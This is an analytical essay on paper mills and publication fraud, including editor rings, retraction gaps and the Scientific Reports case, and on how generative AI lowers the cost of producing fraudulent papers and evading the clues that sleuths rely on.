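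Researchers identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the journal's total. They had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30.2% of those it retracted, and 25 of them had also had their own papers retracted there. Members of one group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their submissions to one another.

This is strong evidence that the problem was concentrated, but the test can't show whether an editor was corrupt or careless. The figures may also exaggerate the concentration, because a publisher that suspects a group is likely to check everything the group handled. PLOS ONE retracted more than half of the papers this group had accepted, with nearly identical notices. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch (*Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*, 2025) that the researchers had used the journal partly because its data are open,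 and that the same problems affect the whole industry.

The team also combined sleuths' lists into a collection of 32,786 papers suspected of coming from paper mills. Their number was doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15 years. If those rates held for a decade, suspected mill papers would increase about a hundredfold and retractions about eightfold.

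The researchers could count only fraud that someone had reported. They acknowledge that fraud may always have been widespread and that better detection could make it appear to be increasing. According to The New York Times (2025), they estimate that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as they have identified. Applying that ratio to the whole collection would give more than three million papers, far above the estimate of 400,000 that other researchers cite. These estimates are too far apart for either to be much use as a total.

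*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The researchers ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 9.87% of them. The flagged share rose from around 1% a year in the early 2000s to 15.4% in the early 2020s, or 26,457 of 171,656 papers. It passed 10% in 2022 even among the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

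In tests, the model caught 87% of known mill papers and wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of genuine ones. The reliability of a flag depends on how common mill papers are. If 100 in every 1,000 cancer papers come from mills, the model would flag 87 of those and, at the 4% rate, 36 genuine papers, so about three flags in ten would be wrong. If the true number is 30 in 1,000, a common estimate for biomedicine as a whole, it would flag 26 mill papers and 39 genuine ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

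The rise over time is harder to explain as error. If the model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, it can't have wrongly flagged 4% of them. Cancer abstracts changed, and paper mills are a likely cause.

Another possible cause, which the tests do not rule out, is that the model mistakes honest Chinese papers for fraudulent ones. The genuine papers used to train it came mostly from four elite journals and from Scandinavia, Finland and Taiwan. Only 101 came from Chinese institutions, all of them in the elite journals. The model flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers, but nobody measured its error rate on ordinary, honest work from Chinese hospitals. Scancar and colleagues point out that most of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, which suggests that it does not simply react to Chinese authors, but a large sample of verified Chinese papers would be a better test. They describe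 a flag as a reason for a person to check the paper, and three journals now use the model this way.

### What retraction misses

Most suspected mill papers stay in the literature unmarked. Using data up to 2020, Richardson and colleagues calculated that journals had retracted only 28.7% of them. They expect the eventual share to be about a quarter.

Removing journals from databases does not stop the sellers. The team followed the website of the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a business that lists journals where it can guarantee publication. Of the journals ARDA listed in 2020, 39 were in the Scopus database. Scopus later dropped 13 of them, or a third, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. In May 2021 ARDA took a group of dropped journals off its list and then added new ones. Its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

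Conferences have similar weaknesses because a small team of organisers often decides which papers to accept. Conference papers had been retracted in bulk before a scientific society retracted 1,400 of them in November 2026. At 45 conferences held between 2009 and 2011 by IEEE, an engineering society, more than a tenth of the papers were later retracted. Richardson and colleagues also found seven IEEE conference series with an unusual number of tortured phrases in every year they took place. IEEE told Retraction Watch that it believes its checks catch almost all substandard submissions.

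A retraction can also come too late to stop others from using a paper. An analysis in August 2026 looked at nearly 2,000 papers linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network and cited in patents, guidelines and policy documents. A link to the network does not prove that a paper is fraudulent. If a journal retracts one of these papers, it can change only its own record. The people responsible for a guideline that cites the paper have to notice the retraction themselves and work out whether their advice depended on the paper.

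## How AI changes the production of fraudulent papers

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ansede reported that Rafael Luque, the suspended Córdoba chemist, used it to "polish" his texts, and that study factories were using text generators (Ansede, 2023). Luque was publishing a study every 37 hours, as the Canadian news site Pieuvre noted.

The university suspended Luque over his jobs at King Saud University in Riyadh and RUDN University in Moscow, not for using AI, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Author of more than 700 articles suspended for 13 years*. Chemistry World's *Prolific Spanish chemist suspended over multiple affiliations* reports that Luque gave much the same reason. Most of those 700 articles came out before ChatGPT existed, so his record can't be due to ChatGPT. Polishing text with a chatbot is also very different from fabricating a paper. A chemist who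 writes in a second language may use a chatbot much as others use a copy editor.

Ansede does not appear to have published a forecast of how AI will affect paper mills. He discusses AI at more length in his article on Scientific Reports, which El País published on 30 November 2026 and the Argentine newspaper La Nación reprinted the next day.

### Scientific Reports

Scientific Reports, which now belongs to Springer Nature, published about 200 papers in 2011, its first year. By 2017 it was the largest journal in the world, with 25,000 papers. It published 22,000 in 2023 and 47,000 in 2025. Ansede describes an avalanche of papers in which flagrant cases of fraudulent text and images made with AI slip through.

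Scientific Reports doubled its output just after chatbots arrived, but AI may not be the only cause. Some of the additional papers may have come from authors who left rival publishers. *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (Matthias, Schares and colleagues, 2026) found that MDPI's output fell by 17.4% between 2022 and 2024. Output at Frontiers, another publisher funded by fees, fell by 29.7% in a single year. The paper suggests that scandals over paper mills and special issues may be part of the reason for these declines.

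At the journal's list price of €2,490 a paper, its 47,000 papers in 2025 would have brought in about €117 million. The true figure is lower, because some authors get waivers or discounts. Matthias and colleagues cite a German comparison in which list prices exceeded actual payments by 20% on average, which would put the journal's revenue at about €98 million.

Ansede also reports a preliminary estimate by the Canadian laboratory behind the study that the journal took in about €400 million in seven years. That averages €57 million a year, about half the 2025 figure, but the journal was much smaller for most of the period. Rueda (2026), in *Scientific Reports*, an article on a Spanish news site, says the journal published 32,181 papers in 2024. If it published around 22,000 a year from 2019 to 2023, the seven-year total would be roughly 189,000, and the journal would have taken in about €2,100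 a paper.

Springer Nature disputes the laboratory's method and has grounds to, because Matthias and colleagues multiply the number of papers by list prices and can't account for waivers given to individual authors. Two of the researchers also have a financial interest in litigation against four of the publishers they studied. The researchers reply that only the publishers know what they receive, and call on them to disclose it. Even if the true figure were much lower, Scientific Reports would still be important to Springer Nature. At its dollar price of $2,690 per paper, the journal would account for more than a fifth of the $575 million that the researchers estimate Springer Nature's fully open journals earned in 2025.

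Ansede's most detailed AI case is a paper on diagnosing autism that the journal published on 19 November 2025. Its first figure included a parent fused to a slab of concrete, a bicycle with an impossible seat, and the labels "Medical Frymblal" and "Factor Fexcectorn". Sleuths flagged it on PubPeer, and it spread on social media. The journal took nine days to add a warning, according to Emory University's *Medical Frymbial*. It retracted the paper in December, and the server hosting the preprint, *Bridging the Gap*, withdrew the preprint.

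The journal's chief editor, Rafal Marszalek, told nobreakthroughs, in *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*, that two independent reviewers had supported acceptance after two rounds of peer review. He said the editor who handled the paper had a strong record and called the case "human error". This is more worrying than if the journal had skipped review, because at least three people had the chance to notice the picture.

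It is less clear what was wrong with the research. Ansede writes that the results turned out to be invented. Marszalek, speaking before the formal retraction, mentioned only concerns about the methodology and one figure. Nick Erickson, who is listed as working on the AI model that the paper used, told nobreakthroughs that the model was a reasonable choice for such a small dataset, though he had "only barely glanced" at the paper. He noticed that the paper got the model's name wrong and guessed that a chatbot had written the background. Some readers suspected that references were invented, but nobreakthroughs found them all. The author did not reply to nobreakthroughs. None of these accounts links the paper to a mill.

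The US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, one of the databases scientists use most to find studies, is now reviewing *Scientific Reports*. On 20 October 2026, Marszalek wrote in an email that the library had paused indexing and archiving of the journal's new papers, which would not appear in PubMed in the meantime (Retraction Watch, *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal*, 2026). The library's published policy allows it to re-evaluate a journal whose annual volume or type of content changes significantly.

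Marszalek told Ansede that growth was the only reason the library had given for its review. He said the journal's editorial standards had not changed and that commercial performance had not motivated any editorial decision. The library does not comment on individual cases. It can remove the journal from PubMed if it finds that the journal no longer meets its standards, but the review is not itself evidence of fraud. Rueda reports 178 retractions in 2026, a third of the 535 in the journal's history. That number could reflect worse papers or a more determined clean-up of old ones.

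### What AI makes cheaper for a mill

A paper mill needs text, data, images and favourable reviews. AI can make all of them cheaper to produce, and this removes some of the clues that sleuths have relied on.

AI has changed the text of fraudulent papers the most. A mill that wanted to reuse a published article once had to pay a writer or run the article through paraphrasing software, which left tortured phrases in place of standard terms. A paper on Parkinson's disease that Scientific Reports published in September 2023 contained 13 of them, including "Parkinson's infection", according to Retraction Watch. The journal has since retracted the paper. A language model can rewrite a copied passage in fluent English and keep the correct terms, so searches for tortured phrases will still find old papers but will miss many new ones.

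Chatbots also left clues, at least at first. Some authors pasted a chatbot's replies into their papers by mistake. Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, searched millions of papers for words that chatbots overuse, such as "meticulous" and "commendable". He estimated that at least 60,000 papers published in 2023, about 1% of the year's output, had been written with AI help, according to an AFP report on ensegundos.do, *la ia se inmiscuye en las publicaciones cientificas* (2024). His estimate covers AI use in general, not just fraud, and many of those authors may have done what Luque said he did. Such clues also become rarer as the models improve. References to nonexistent studies were once a common sign of a chatbot, but on 28 November 2026 Retraction Watch titled its weekly digest "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

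AI can produce a plausible table of results without the copied rows or impossible averages that expose a careless forger. Reviewers then learn little from checking whether the numbers look right, and need to ask where they came from. They don't always ask, even when the answer is easy to find. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, looked into a set of photographs that researchers had used to train a stroke-detection model for a paper in Scientific Reports. The supposed patients included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie. Others had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke.

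That dataset came from Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data. Barnett and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson also examined two Kaggle datasets of patient records, on stroke and diabetes, which showed signs of fabrication. They traced the data into published papers and, in some cases, into clinical use. Journals have retracted several of the papers. Kaggle removed the photographs because of a copyright complaint, months after sleuths flagged them. None of this required generative AI, but it suggests that invented data can spread widely before anyone checks its origin, and AI makes such data easier to invent.

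Elisabeth Bik and other sleuths rely on finding repeated photographs. Image generators threaten this method because a mill that can generate a new picture of cells for every paper doesn't need to reuse one.

Most of the AI images that have led to retractions were obviously wrong. In a well-known case, researchers illustrated a paper with a picture of a rat that had enormous genitals and nonsensical labels. They disclosed that they had used the image generator Midjourney, according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. The New England Journal of Medicine, one of the most selective journals in medicine, also retracted a paper because of a patient photograph manipulated with AI, according to Tangermann in *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper*. These cases are little help in estimating how many convincing fakes have gone unnoticed.

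AI also makes reviews easy to produce. The duplicated wording and fast replies that exposed Hindawi's review rings are weaker clues now, because a chatbot can word every report differently and honest reviewers who use chatbots may reply quickly too. In *Ciencia con IA*, the Spanish geneticist Montoliu (2026) writes that AI systems, not people, now carry out more than half of all reviews of papers. The significance of that figure depends on whether it includes reviewers who read the manuscript and used AI only to tidy their comments. Montoliu adds that AI is excellent at assessing work that resembles earlier work but tends to reject new ideas. If he is right, AI review would suit mills, because their papers are often close copies of a standard design.

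AI reduces the cost of writing a fraudulent paper much more than the cost of getting it accepted when a mill has to pay someone inside the journal. Anzen offered Szabo $1,000 to place a finished manuscript and, judging by its screenshots, paid writers $1,500 an article. AI could remove most of the writer's fee but not the editor's. The buyer also still needs a real name in the author list. Adverts, borrowed email addresses and unusual links between authors and editors should therefore remain useful clues after tortured phrases disappear.

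AI might take business away from mills. A researcher who needs a publication and doesn't care much about its quality can now produce a passable manuscript alone, for far less than a mill charges. Researchers would then buy fewer papers, but the ones they produced themselves wouldn't necessarily be better, and nobody could identify them by matching them to a mill's adverts.

### Fraud, volume and weak checks

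The clearest evidence of a change in output comes from papers based on NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews, medical examinations and laboratory tests. Its data are free to download. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (PLOS Biology, 2025), Suchak, Spick and colleagues found 341 papers that used the survey to link a single factor, such as a vitamin level, to a single health condition. Researchers published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024.

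Such papers are easy to mass-produce because the survey has so many variables. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 20 tests of unrelated variables will appear to find a link. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs can expect about 50 false findings, each of which could become a paper. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each linked depression to a single factor. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of the links remained significant.

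This shows a large amount of weak research, some of it probably wrong, but it doesn't establish fraud, since the data are real and choosing a poor method is not fraud. Suchak and colleagues suggest paper mills and AI as possible explanations without establishing either for individual papers. AI is probably not the only cause, because the number of papers had already risen about eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. AI may well have sped up a practice that was already spreading.

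An obstetrics journal accepted a nonsensical article written with ChatGPT, which is evidence that the journal's checks failed. Editors accepted nonsense before chatbots existed, as the Hindawi papers show, and a single case isn't enough to tell how often it happens now.

A 2026 study examined 1,655 records that credit apparently fictitious authors. This practice comes closer to fraud, because inventing an author misleads readers no matter who wrote the text. But it seems different from the trade Ansede describes, since people who pay a mill want publications under their own names that can help them get jobs. Invented names could still be useful for manipulating citations, which appeared to be the purpose of the false ResearchGate profiles in the Corchado case.

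arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints, offers a measure of volume alone. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its staff explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that the limit was a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported. A thin paper can be entirely honest, and a cap on each person would do little to stop a mill whose clients all submit under their own names. It does, however, show how quickly extra papers can overwhelm the people who have to check them.

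### Whether AI makes the problem worse

Reese Richardson, first author of the 2025 study of organised fraud, warned when it came out that the system was not prepared for the fraud already taking place, and certainly not for generative AI. He was also concerned about what would be accepted as scientific fact and used to train future AI models. His results support the warning about existing fraud, since the number of suspected mill papers was already growing much faster than the number of retractions. Those figures came largely from a period before mills could use good text generators.

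The same chronology supports a reply to him. *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, published in The Conversation, describes how mills industrialised their business over the decade before 2025. For most of that time they had no chatbots. The incentives to buy and accept such papers are also older than chatbots. If those incentives stayed the same, banning AI would return mills to paraphrasing software and hired writers, which they used to get thousands of papers into Hindawi's journals.

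AI also has honest uses, which are probably much more common than fraudulent ones. It helps researchers who think clearly but write English badly, and who might once have used the same paraphrasing software as a paper mill. A journal that rejected every text with signs of AI would punish many of them. Publishers also use AI to screen papers. Wiley added it to its checks after the Hindawi affair, and three journals use the cancer-paper model developed by Scancar and colleagues.

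Screening is a limited defence. Scancar and colleagues trained their model on papers that journals had already retracted, so it learned to recognise how mills wrote in the past. A mill can change its style by switching software, but developers can't retrain a detector on the new papers until someone identifies them. An investigator also has to examine each flagged paper. AI has made papers much easier to write, but finding out whether an experiment took place still means contacting the authors, asking for their records and checking with their institution.
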